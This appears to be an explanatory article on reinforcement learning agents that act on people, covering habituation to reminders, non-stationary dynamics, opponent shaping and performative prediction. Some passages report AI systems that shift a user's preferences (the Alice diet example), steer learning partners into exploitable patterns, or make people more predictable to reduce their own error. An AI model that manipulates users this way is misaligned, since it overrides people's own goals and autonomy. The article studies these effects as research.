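# Reinforcement learning agents that shape human behaviour, and the limits of training them on simulated users

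## A person as the environment of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. In the field's best-known successes the environment was a game, a racing simulator or a robot's surroundings, but it can also be a person. An agent might choose when a phone app suggests a walk, which exercise a tutoring program sets, what a recommender system puts in a feed or how a chatbot answers a question, and then learn from what the person does next. But people change in response to what the agent does, and nobody can reset a person after a bad run. Developers therefore often train an agent on simulated people before using it with real ones.

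### One reminder app, and the terms it needs

An app might decide once a day whether to remind its user to go for a walk. Real systems make similar choices. HeartSteps, a research app that promotes physical activity, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues designed its algorithm for people with stage 1 hypertension (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). LinkedIn has used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send or drop a notification, according to *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025).

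The *state* describes the situation at the moment of decision. For HeartSteps it includes the user's location, the temperature, the steps of the past half hour, yesterday's total, and a running measure of how many suggestions the user has recently received. The *action* is to send a suggestion or not. The *reward* is the number the agent tries to maximize, here a logarithm of the steps in the 30 minutes after the decision. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. A crude policy would be to send suggestions only on dry weekdays. The *transition function*, written *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*. An *episode* is one complete run, such as one participant's 90 days in a trial.

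A *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a transition function and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that a modeller can always meet this condition by treating the whole history as the state, although such a state may be too large to use. The usual theory also assumes that the transition function stays the same over time.

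The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over the episode, which may differ from the policy with the highest reward today. *StepCountJITAI* (Karine and Marlin, 2024) illustrates the difference with a simulated person who receives messages. In its basic version, without random noise, each message raises a habituation level by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, and each day without a message lowers that level by a tenth. A generic message adds 50 steps multiplied by one minus the level. Sending a message never reduces the same day's steps, so an agent that maximises only today's steps will send one every day. If the level starts at zero, it reaches 1 on day 20, after which messages add no steps, and the total over 50 days is 475 extra steps. Sending a message every other day adds about 834.

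A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm that treats each decision as a separate problem with its own immediate reward. Bandits learn faster because they have less to estimate, but a plain bandit would fall into the daily-message trap.

A real phone cannot measure habituation directly. It records steps and opened messages, and the agent has to infer the rest. Researchers call this *partial observability*, meaning that the agent's observations show only part of the state or contain errors. This is normal with people, because moods, intentions and attention can only be observed indirectly.

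When there are only a few states, a reinforcement learning agent can keep a table of how well each action has done in each state. No table could list every possible conversation or every pattern of friendships in a group, so a "deep" reinforcement learning agent uses a neural network instead. The network's adjustable parameters turn a state into a probability for each action, often along with an estimate of the reward still to come. Training changes the parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The network can then respond to states that were not in its training, but setting its many parameters takes a great deal of experience.

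### Putting the person in the environment's place

Under these definitions, the environment can be a person. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of the first HeartSteps trial, states, "We consider users as environments." Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) work out the idea in full for chat assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The observation is the conversation up to the user's latest message, and the action is the assistant's reply. The next observation depends on what the user writes back, so the user is the transition function. The assistant cannot directly observe what the user wants from the conversation, and people rarely express it completely in one message. They also rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience, so the same reply can lead to many different continuations.

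The environment can be a group of people. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to recommend which members of a 16-player group should make or break connections with each other in a cooperation game. The players could refuse its recommendations.

A reminder sent on Monday can change how a person responds to one on Friday, whereas an unchanging chess program poses the same problem in the thousandth game as in the first, regardless of how the agent played the earlier games. The survey by Gazi and colleagues gives the example of an agent that beat champion human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then ran it with no further learning. Its opponents varied, but the cars, the physics and the criteria for winning stayed the same. A person also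 has no built-in score, so the designer has to choose something measurable, such as steps in the next half hour. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that whether optimizing such short-term proxies improves lasting health is a separate question.

Such an agent also differs from a program that only predicts people. As long as nobody acts on its forecasts, a model that predicts who will walk tomorrow has no effect on anyone's walking, and it receives the same data whatever it predicts. An agent's data depend on its choices. The app records how a user responded to the reminder it sent, but not what that user would have done that day without it. To learn what effect reminders have, it has to try both sending and not sending them, including whichever option currently looks worse. A predictor can easily become part of an agent, as happens when a platform uses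 predictions of clicks to decide what people see.

### Four ways in which people adapt

From here on, adaptation means any lasting change in how a person responds to the agent. It can happen in at least four ways.

*Learning* is a gain in knowledge or skill. A pupil who has grasped fractions answers the same exercise differently than a month ago, and a good tutoring program should have moved on by then. But the program cannot directly observe the pupil's knowledge or motivation. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025) sets up three versions of the tutoring problem. The tutor observes both knowledge and motivation in one version, only motivation in another, as if it could ask about it at the start of every session, and neither in the hardest.

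*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, as when people who move next to a railway stop noticing the trains. *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* (2020) describes an app that rewarded its users with fish in a virtual aquarium. Interviews suggested that participants had got used to the fish, and the theory behind the app offered two remedies, a break and more variety. The language-learning company Duolingo found the same pattern in about 200 million practice reminders sent over 34 days. Reminders worked best when the learner had never seen the wording before, and the novelty then wore off, so its engineers had to modify their bandit algorithm to hold back recently used messages. Habituation is not always quick, however, and may not be inevitable. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* describes a 30-day trial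 in which 349 users of Drink Less, an app for cutting down on alcohol, were randomly assigned each day to receive a notification or not. A notification raised the chance of opening the app within the hour about 3.5-fold, and the researchers detected no significant change in that effect over the month.

In a *preference change*, what the person wants changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does this better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. Unlike a habituated user, who still wants to walk but overlooks the reminder, Alice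 now judges success by a different standard, so it is not obvious whether the assistant should satisfy her original preferences or her current ones.

*Deliberate strategy* means that a person behaves differently in order to influence the agent. For example, someone may skip a song they enjoy to avoid getting twenty more like it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using 750 participants and a custom-built music player. Participants who read that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who read that it relied on listening time. The assignment was random, so differences in musical taste are unlikely to explain the result. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported similar behaviour on the platforms they normally use.

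An agent can't easily tell why a user's responses have changed. Suppose a user stops responding to walking reminders. The daily walk may have become routine, so the reminders are no longer needed. Or the user may have stopped noticing them, lost interest in walking, or started ignoring them in the hope of getting fewer. The phone records no response in every case, but depending on the reason, the sensible next step might be to stop the reminders, pause and reword them, or ask the user.

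### Why agents seldom start out on people

The most obvious obstacle is the number of trials. Karine and Marlin ran deep reinforcement learning algorithms on their simulated recipient for 1,500 episodes of up to 50 days each, with one decision a day. That is up to 75,000 days, or about 205 years, of one person's life. The first HeartSteps trial followed 37 adults for 42 days with five decisions a day, which yields at most 7,770 decisions. Developers also run an algorithm repeatedly to adjust its settings, and *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) observes that every adjustment would require another user study if the algorithm were trained on people. Pooling data from many users helps, but the resulting policy may suit the average user and few of the actual users.

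Human responses are also slow. A video game returns its score in a fraction of a second and can run on a thousand machines at once. HeartSteps has to wait half an hour to count steps, and an outcome such as cardiovascular health may take six months to show, by which time hundreds of decisions could have contributed to it. Most algorithms need many interactions before they perform well, and users may have lost interest by then, which Liao and colleagues list among the main difficulties of their field.

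An untrained policy can also do harm. The policy of McKee and colleagues began as a random mapping, so the agent made random recommendations at the start of training. This is harmless in a simulator, but random advice to a patient may be dangerous, and random messages are at best a nuisance. They can also end the experiment, since a user who deletes the app supplies no further data.

Where these obstacles are small, companies do train on real people. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a code editor whose suggestion model learns from what programmers accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, programmers respond almost immediately, and a poor suggestion does little harm. Few health apps or classrooms meet these conditions. Companies can instead train on records of past interactions, as LinkedIn did, but such records contain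 only people's responses to what earlier policies did.

### The simulated user

Developers usually train or test a learning agent on a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person. It may consist of hand-written rules, a model fitted to recorded choices, or a language model instructed to play the part. Unlike a person, it never tires or leaves for good, and developers can reset it at will. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* describes a pure form of this arrangement, in which one network learns to simulate the person and then generates unlimited data, from which a second network learns how to intervene.

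Some teams use simulated people only to choose an algorithm, and leave the learning for the real deployment. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, recommend simulating a whole population before each costly trial and updating the simulation with the trial's data. Such a model can quickly go out of date. In their own example, the data used to prepare for the second HeartSteps trial came from sedentary adults in Michigan who wore a Jawbone tracker. The new participants had hypertension and lived in Seattle, and the Jawbone was no longer on sale.

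A simulated user can mislead an agent in a more basic way, by leaving out adaptation. If the recipient described earlier never habituated, every message would add 50 steps. Over 50 days, daily messages would add 2,500 steps and messages every other day 1,250, so an agent trained on this recipient would learn to send them daily. But for someone who habituates at the original rate, daily messages would add 475 steps, compared with 834 for messages every other day. More training on the same simulator would only reinforce the mistake. Simulators that converse may also depart from their instructions, give unreliable rewards or leak the answer to the task. *EAU* (2026), a proposal for revising simulators during training, aims to correct these problems.

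The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real people, or between an agent's results with each. To be useful, a simulator must be right about whatever determines which policy is best, though it can be wrong about other things. For an agent that acts on people, this includes how they will change. Suh and colleagues propose judging a simulator by how well the assistant trained on it serves real users. The most common type of simulator failed this test in their study.

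Evidence on how learning agents affect people comes from several kinds of research. Mathematical theory can show what an agent has an incentive to do if people change in an assumed way, but not whether people do change that way. Simulation studies can show that an algorithm copes with habituation or drifting tastes, but only of the kind the programmer built in. In laboratory experiments, agents interact with real people, mostly in short games for small sums. Comparisons of simulated and real users measure the gap between them directly, but only for the tasks and groups they cover. Field trials come closest to the conditions that matter because they follow people through weeks or months of ordinary life, but they are the slowest and most expensive.

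## Why a person who adapts breaks the assumption of fixed dynamics

A decision process is *stationary* if its transition function *T*ₜ and its reward function are the same at every time *t*. The state can still change, so a user can be at home in the morning and at work by noon. But the same action in the same state must always have the same probability of each result, or the agent could not pool its observations from March with those from June. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the assumption of stationarity, as *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) points out.

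### Change from outside and change the agent causes

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call non-stationarity *passive* if only outside causes change the environment, *active* if the agent's own past actions change it, and *hybrid* if both do. Suppose an app reminds people to walk. They walk less in winter whatever the app does, which is passive change, but they also grow indifferent to its reminders, which is active change. Both will occur if the app runs for a year.

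Chandak and colleagues divide the agent's interaction with its environment into episodes. *M*ᵢ is the environment during episode *i*, and *H*ᵢ is the record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards in that episode. The probability of the next environment is Pr(*M*ᵢ₊₁ | *M*ᵢ, *H*ᵢ). If *H*ᵢ makes no difference to this probability, the change is passive.

Much of the theory covers only passive change, which happens regardless of what the agent does. In *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025), the transition function changes at set times and stays fixed in between. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) also treats change as a function of time. It describes the agent as chasing a moving target, the policy that is best at the moment, and concludes that the agent must explore more than usual and forget old data at the right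 speed. Under active change, the agent's own actions also affect which policy is best.

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the danger with a robot that does one task a day. It gets a reward of 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both. An algorithm built for passive change would treat the wear as independent of the robot's actions. Since running brings a higher reward than walking on any given day, the algorithm would have the robot run every day, which makes the wear worse.

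### A reminder schedule that wears out its own effect

A reminder app can have the same problem, as Karine and Marlin showed with a simulated recipient. In a second example, the long-run effect of each schedule is easy to calculate. Let *h* be the user's responsiveness, which starts at 1. A reminder gets a response with probability 0.5*h* and then multiplies *h* by 0.7. A day without a reminder brings no response, but closes 30% of the gap between *h* and 1.

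Under daily reminders, the expected responses are 0.5, 0.35, 0.245 and so on. However long the reminders continue, the expected total never exceeds 0.5 / (1 − 0.7), or about 1.67 responses. The tenth reminder has only a 2% chance of success.

If the app sends a reminder every second day, *h* falls to 0.7*h* and then recovers to 0.49*h* + 0.3 before the next one. It settles at 0.588, where the two effects balance. Each reminder then has a 29.4% chance of a response, or 0.147 responses a day. With a reminder every third day, *h* recovers further, to 0.776, but the app sends fewer reminders and gets only 0.129 responses a day.

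| Schedule | Long-run *h* when a reminder goes out | Long-run responses per day | Expected responses in the first 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Every second day | 0.588 | 0.147 | 7.76 |
| Every third day | 0.776 | 0.129 | 6.77 |
| Coin toss each day | 0.5 on average | 0.125 | 6.67 |

A learner that maximises only the immediate response again sends a reminder every day, the worst schedule in the table, because 0.5*h* is always more than zero. Its estimates of the immediate response can be correct, but it ignores how each reminder affects later responses. Suppose the app already sends reminders every second day and adds one on a rest day. The extra reminder adds 0.206 expected responses that day but reduces expected responses over the following weeks by 0.294, because the user is less responsive to every later reminder.

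Measuring the immediate effect more carefully would not help. An experiment that decided by coin toss each day whether to send a reminder would correctly find that a reminder raises the chance of a same-day response by 25 percentage points on average. But an app that sent reminders every day because of this result would do worse than one that kept tossing the coin. A short pilot would also mislead, because daily reminders stay ahead of every-second-day reminders for the first six days and fall behind only on the seventh.

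Even dynamic regret, the usual performance measure for changing environments, fails to detect this problem. *Regret* is the reward an algorithm loses compared with some benchmark. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, distinguish static regret, where the benchmark is the best single policy for the whole period, from dynamic regret, where it is the best policy for each episode. They rightly call dynamic regret the more demanding measure. But if each day in the reminder example counts as an episode, daily reminders have zero dynamic regret, because sending one is the best choice each day given the *h* left by earlier reminders.

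### Bandits with habituation and recovery

Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, built this kind of change into a bandit model. Each action has a hidden state *x* that follows *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ + *K*, where *u*ₜ is 1 if the agent chose the action and 0 otherwise, and limits keep *x* within a fixed range. Setting *A* = 0.7, *B* = −0.3 and *K* = 0.3 gives the reminder example. Their algorithm, ROGUE-UCB, estimates the unknown quantities from past rewards. It then chooses the action whose reward could plausibly be highest given the data, so it also tries uncertain actions.

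They first compared it with other algorithms on an artificial problem with two actions and 20,000 decisions. An algorithm for stationary problems settled on one action and kept losing reward. Two algorithms for changing environments, one that discounts old data and one that discards it, did worse than choosing at random. Both assume that rewards change rarely and independently of the agent's choices. Forgetting is sensible under that assumption, but here it removed the information about how the agent's choices had affected the rewards.

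The second comparison used data from a five-month trial of a diabetes prevention app, in which 30 adults received a daily message from one of five categories, such as knowledge or social support. Mintz and colleagues fitted a model to each patient and simulated 1,000 days of messages. The simulated patients took about 1,000 more steps a day with ROGUE-UCB than with the next best algorithm. But they habituated and recovered exactly as ROGUE-UCB assumes, so the result is an estimate of how much the right model would help if real people behaved that way.

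ROGUE-UCB also does not plan ahead. It could do well anyway because it had to send a message every day, and sending the freshest kind gave the other four time to recover. If it could also stay silent, for a reward of zero, it would send a reminder every day in the example above, even if it knew *h* exactly.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models enjoyment of an item as falling with repetition and rebounding with rest. If all items are equally attractive and wear out and recover at the same rate, planning is unnecessary. The greedy policy, which always picks the best item of the moment, is optimal and rotates through them. If the items differ, it can be better to plan ahead and let the current favourite rest a little longer. The reminder app is an extreme case, because one "item", the reminder, wears out and the other, silence,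 has no value in itself.

Their remedy is to plan several steps at a time. Planning the reminders in two-day blocks yields about 0.128 responses a day in the long run, compared with zero for one-day planning. Longer blocks come closer to the optimum but take more computation. The best long-run schedule is a reminder every second day. This follows from their theorem on identical items, because the sum being maximised has the same form. If the agent does not know the rates of wear and recovery, their algorithm first chooses each item repeatedly, estimates the rates from the results, and then plans.

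An agent that quickly settles on what works stops collecting evidence about the other actions. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for micro-randomised trials, in which an app repeatedly decides at random whether to give each participant a treatment. Its algorithm chooses actions at random, favouring those that look better but giving every action at least a set minimum probability. In tests built on data from two such trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder, this preserved enough variation to detect treatment effects with little extra regret.

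### Forecasting a new policy from data that an old policy changed

Developers use *off-policy evaluation* to estimate how a new policy would perform before they switch to it, from an old policy's records alone. Active change makes this harder because the old policy shaped the trend in the records as well as the individual responses. Suppose an app has sent reminders almost daily and its user has become less responsive every week. Even the few well-spaced reminders in the records will have worked less well over time. Extrapolating that trend would predict a decline under a schedule with fewer reminders, which would never have caused one.

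Chandak and colleagues developed a method, OPEN, that corrects for this. If each episode is a week, it works as follows.

1. *Re-estimate each past week for the new policy.* OPEN weights the recorded rewards by how likely the new policy would have been to take the recorded actions, relative to the old one. If the old policy sent a reminder with probability 0.5 and the new one would do so with probability 0.2, a day with a reminder gets a weight of 0.4 and a day without one gets 1.6. The weights of successive days multiply. The result, *Ĵ*ᵢ, is an unbiased but noisy estimate of what the new policy would have earned in week *i*.
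2. *Correct the change between weeks.* The user who entered week *i* + 1 had just spent week *i* under the old policy. OPEN therefore multiplies *Ĵ*ᵢ₊₁ by *ρ*ᵢ, the full weight of week *i*, which gives more influence to weeks in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would have. Chandak and colleagues prove that *ρ*ᵢ*Ĵ*ᵢ₊₁ equals, on average, what the new policy would have earned in week *i* + 1 if it had also been running in week *i*.
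3. *Fit the trend.* OPEN learns to predict each week's performance from that of the week before. Ordinary regression would underestimate this relationship, however many weeks of data there were, because its inputs are noisy. So OPEN first predicts *Ĵ*ᵢ from *Ĵ*ᵢ₋₁ and uses the smoothed value instead. This works because *Ĵ*ᵢ₋₁ is uncorrelated with the noise in *Ĵ*ᵢ. Statisticians call such a helper an *instrumental variable*.
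4. *Forecast.* OPEN applies the fitted relationship repeatedly to predict the coming weeks, and adds up the results.

The full version also weights the regression errors instead of the targets, which keeps a few very large weights from dominating.

If the new policy is the same as the old one, all the weights equal 1 and it doesn't matter whether the change was active or passive. Developers therefore need to know which it was only when they intend to change the policy.

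OPEN makes two demanding assumptions. The first is that the old policy had a reasonable chance of taking every action the new one might take, which a minimum probability like the one Li and colleagues used would help to ensure. The second is that the environment may change, but only in a fixed way, and that a policy's recent performance is enough to predict how its performance will change next. Chandak and colleagues give the counterexample of a motor that deteriorates without any visible effect until it breaks. A user who answers reminders as usual until the day they delete the app would be similar.

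The robot mostly walked under the old policy and mostly ran under the new one. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster under the new policy than it had in the records. The other tests used a car whose engine wears down, a simulator of type 1 diabetes and a simulated air ambulance service. None of the tests involved human behaviour. OPEN generally predicted future performance better than a method that ignored change and one that allowed only for passive change, but its errors could still be large when the environment changed quickly. It gives a single forecast without a margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues warn that using it unmodified where safety is critical would be irresponsible.

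### The objection that this is only a hidden state

One could object that the reminder example is stationary, because the user follows the same two rules on every date. If *h* is part of the state, the transition function never changes, and ordinary planning finds the every-second-day schedule. Chandak and colleagues accept the general point that any source of change can be moved into an unobserved state, which leaves one large stationary problem.

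The objection is mathematically correct, but how much it helps depends on whether the agent can learn the enlarged problem from the data it will get. In the reminder example it can, because there is only one extra variable, and an agent that knows the two rates can calculate *h* from its log of reminders. If it does not know the rates, it can estimate them from many similar users, each of whom starts at *h* = 1. Li and colleagues pool data this way in their model, where each user has an individual state but each treatment has the same effect on everyone. In a simulator, the developer can also reset the user and try another schedule from the same starting point.

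The enlarged problem soon becomes difficult when there are more variables or the agent knows less. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the number of states to plan over grows exponentially with the number of decisions, even when the agent knows all the rates and nothing is random. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* that there is often no mechanistic model of how users respond to health apps. They list the unobserved burden of treatment among the reasons rewards may appear to drift.

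Some processes also cannot return to their earlier states. Chandak and colleagues give the example of public health, which decades of past treatment have shaped. A health system cannot go back to an earlier decade to try a different policy, but standard methods for endless processes assume that the process can return to every state.

Even a long record may include no data on the states that matter. Suppose an app has always sent daily reminders. Its data would look the same whether a day of rest restores 30% of the lost responsiveness or none, because no day of rest ever occurred. But the best policy differs between the two cases. If rest restores nothing, the app gets 1.67 responses in total however it spaces its reminders, so there is no point in waiting. Neither adding *h* to the state nor collecting more data from the same schedule would show which case applies.

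The objection is weakest when the person has beliefs about how the agent works. In the music-player experiment of Cen and colleagues, participants changed their behaviour according to what they had read about the algorithm. The formula *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) would still apply to such people in principle, but *s* would have to include their beliefs about the agent's policy, and those beliefs may change whenever the policy does.

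### Agents that remember and infer

The simplest remedy is to give the policy a memory. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) analyses an agent that compresses its entire history into one of a finite number of internal states and acts on that state alone. Its result depends on both the rule for updating the memory and the policy that uses it, and no policy can recover information that the memory has dropped.

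In the reminder example, the agent only needs to remember whether it sent a reminder yesterday. It can then send one every other day and reach the optimum of 0.147 responses a day. Without memory, it can only send with some fixed probability each day, and the best it can do is toss a coin, which gets 0.125 responses a day. The running measure of recent suggestions in HeartSteps is a hand-designed memory of this kind. But the agent must also take later rewards into account, or it will send a reminder today even though it remembers sending one yesterday.

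Larger models can learn what to remember. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the model's parameters stay fixed after training, and it adapts by reading a record of recent states, actions and rewards. This avoids the problems of retraining on data that the agent has altered. Run and Ding (2026), in their survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, warn that such a record goes out of date. A user's quick replies in the first week can mislead the model once the user has habituated, and become informative again after a long break. They argue that the usual tests, which measure average reward or success on new tasks, do not show whether a model can cope with these changes. They recommend measuring how quickly the model recovers after a change and how much outdated records harm its performance.

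Another approach is to model the other party's strategy directly. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) imagine a self-driving car that tries to slow the traffic behind it. The first time it brakes, the driver behind slows down too. If there was no visible reason for braking, that driver may overtake the next time.

Their method, LILI, represents the other party's strategy during encounter *i* by a short list of numbers, *z*ᵢ. The strategy stays the same within an encounter and may change between encounters, depending on what happened. One neural network, the encoder, predicts *z*ᵢ from the record of the previous encounter. A second, the decoder, uses *z*ᵢ to predict the transitions and rewards in the current one. Training both networks to make the decoder's predictions accurate leads *z*ᵢ to capture the parts of the strategy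 that affect transitions and rewards, although the agent never observes the strategy itself. The policy chooses actions based on the current state and *z*ᵢ.

Because the policy maximises reward over the whole series of encounters, it can learn to give up some reward now to bring about a more favourable strategy from the other party later. This required no special reward for influence. Xie and colleagues tested LILI in four simulated environments and on two robot arms playing air hockey, where the agent learned to lead its opponent to aim at the places the agent could block best. LILI outperformed the alternatives, but its partners were all programmed. The method also assumes that the other party's strategy changes predictably, which Xie and colleagues consider reasonable for people but did not test on them.

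### Agents that anticipate how the other side learns

If the other party is a learning algorithm, an agent can calculate how its behaviour will affect that learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this, called LOLA. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the parameters of two players' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected total rewards. A naive learner adjusts *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), as if the other player were fixed. A LOLA learner instead increases *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η*∇₂*V*₂ is the step the other player is about to take to improve its own reward. Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to *θ*₂, and *η* sets the size of the step.

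The LOLA update therefore contains an extra term, proportional to (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂. The factor ∇₂*V*₁ measures how player 1's reward would change if player 2 behaved differently. The factor ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how player 1's behaviour affects the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product pushes player 1 towards behaviour that leads player 2 to learn in ways that increase player 1's reward.

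Foerster and colleagues tried this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs of naive learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's previous move and so rewards cooperation.

LOLA would be hard to apply to a person. It needs the other player's parameters, or an estimate of them from behaviour, and it assumes that the other player takes naive gradient steps. It also models only one of that player's learning steps ahead. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption is wrong when the other player learns in any other way, including when it is another LOLA agent. In that case, each agent acts as if it could shape its opponent without having to adapt to the opponent's attempts to shape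 it. Earlier researchers had called this behaviour "arrogant".

Later methods learn to shape through trial and error instead. The agent plays a series of episodes against a partner that learns between them, and updates its own policy only after the whole series, to increase its total reward. It doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or learning rule. The period over which the agent counts reward now includes the partner's adaptation, which is the same correction the reminder app needed.

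Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, extended the approach to language models. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, played repeated games. One, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after a trial of five episodes, and its prompt contained the latest moves and a running count of all earlier outcomes in the trial. When both copies were naive learners, they ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper could steer its partner into exploitable patterns in competitive games, and towards cooperation in games where both could gain. Training took 200 to 300 epochs, with five games running in parallel. Few people would play that many rounds, so an agent that learned to shape people in this way would almost certainly have to practise on simulated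 ones.

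## Feedback loops and rewards for changing people, in theory

LOLA models how another party learns, but an agent can change that party without doing so. Even a model that only makes predictions can change people once somebody acts on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then retrains its model on the results, it creates a feedback loop.

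### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let *θ* be a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) the loss, which measures the model's error on a data point *z*. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about, PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)] with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

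A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it would itself produce. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower error on the same data from *D*(*θ*), so retraining it on those data returns the same model.

Suppose a platform predicts the probability *x* that a person will click on a certain kind of item, and displays such items more prominently when *x* is higher, so the actual click probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6*x*. Each retraining sets *x* to the click rate just observed. If the first prediction is 0.2, the platform observes click rates of 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435 in the first three rounds. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, and the prediction settles at 0.5, where the person clicks half the time.

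The expected squared error is 0.20 + 0.20*x* − 0.20*x*², which is highest at exactly this point.

| Prediction *x* | Resulting click probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The error is the sum of the person's own unpredictability, *p*(1 − *p*) for a click probability *p*, and the squared difference between the prediction *x* and *p*. At the stable point the prediction is right, but the person is as unpredictable as possible, so the error is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. If the platform instead predicts a click with certainty, it is wrong by 20 percentage points, but the person has become more predictable, and the error falls to 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A system that foresees its influence can therefore lower its error by making the person more predictable. The error is the same whether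 the person ends up clicking 20% or 80% of the time, because it does not measure which is better for the person.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *α*/*β*. The sensitivity *ε* limits how much the data can change for a given change in the parameters, measured by the *earth mover's distance*. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is probability moved times distance. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data, and *α* is the least curvature the loss has in the parameters. Under this condition, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*α*. For squared error, *α* and *β* are both 2, so the click example meets the condition with *ε* = 0.6.

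They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together if influence is weak and the loss is strongly curved. The distance is at most 2*Lε*/*α*, where *L* limits how much the loss can vary with the data. In the click example this bound is 0.6, which rules nothing out, because every prediction between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the stable point. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) study cases where stable models are far from optimal. They identify conditions under which performative risk is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one and developers can minimise the risk directly. If the click probability is *a* + *bx*, the risk is convex only when *b* is at most 0.5. If *b* is between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges, usually to a prediction between 0 and 1, but the prediction with the lowest error is always either 0 or 1.

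Weaker influence also rewards some exaggeration. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts 0.5 + *θ* as the chance that a biased coin lands heads, and the prediction adds to the bias. If the true chance is 0.6 + 0.3*θ*, the stable model predicts 64.3%, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 75%, which raises the true chance to 67.5%.

### Loops that never settle, and mixtures of models

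Retraining can also cycle forever. Suppose an outcome occurs exactly when the model predicts a value below 0.5. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1, and no stable prediction exists. Sudden jumps like this occur wherever people act on a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin's public schools, where pupils with predicted scores below a cut-off qualify for help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. Even when a single stable model exists, finding it can belong to a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

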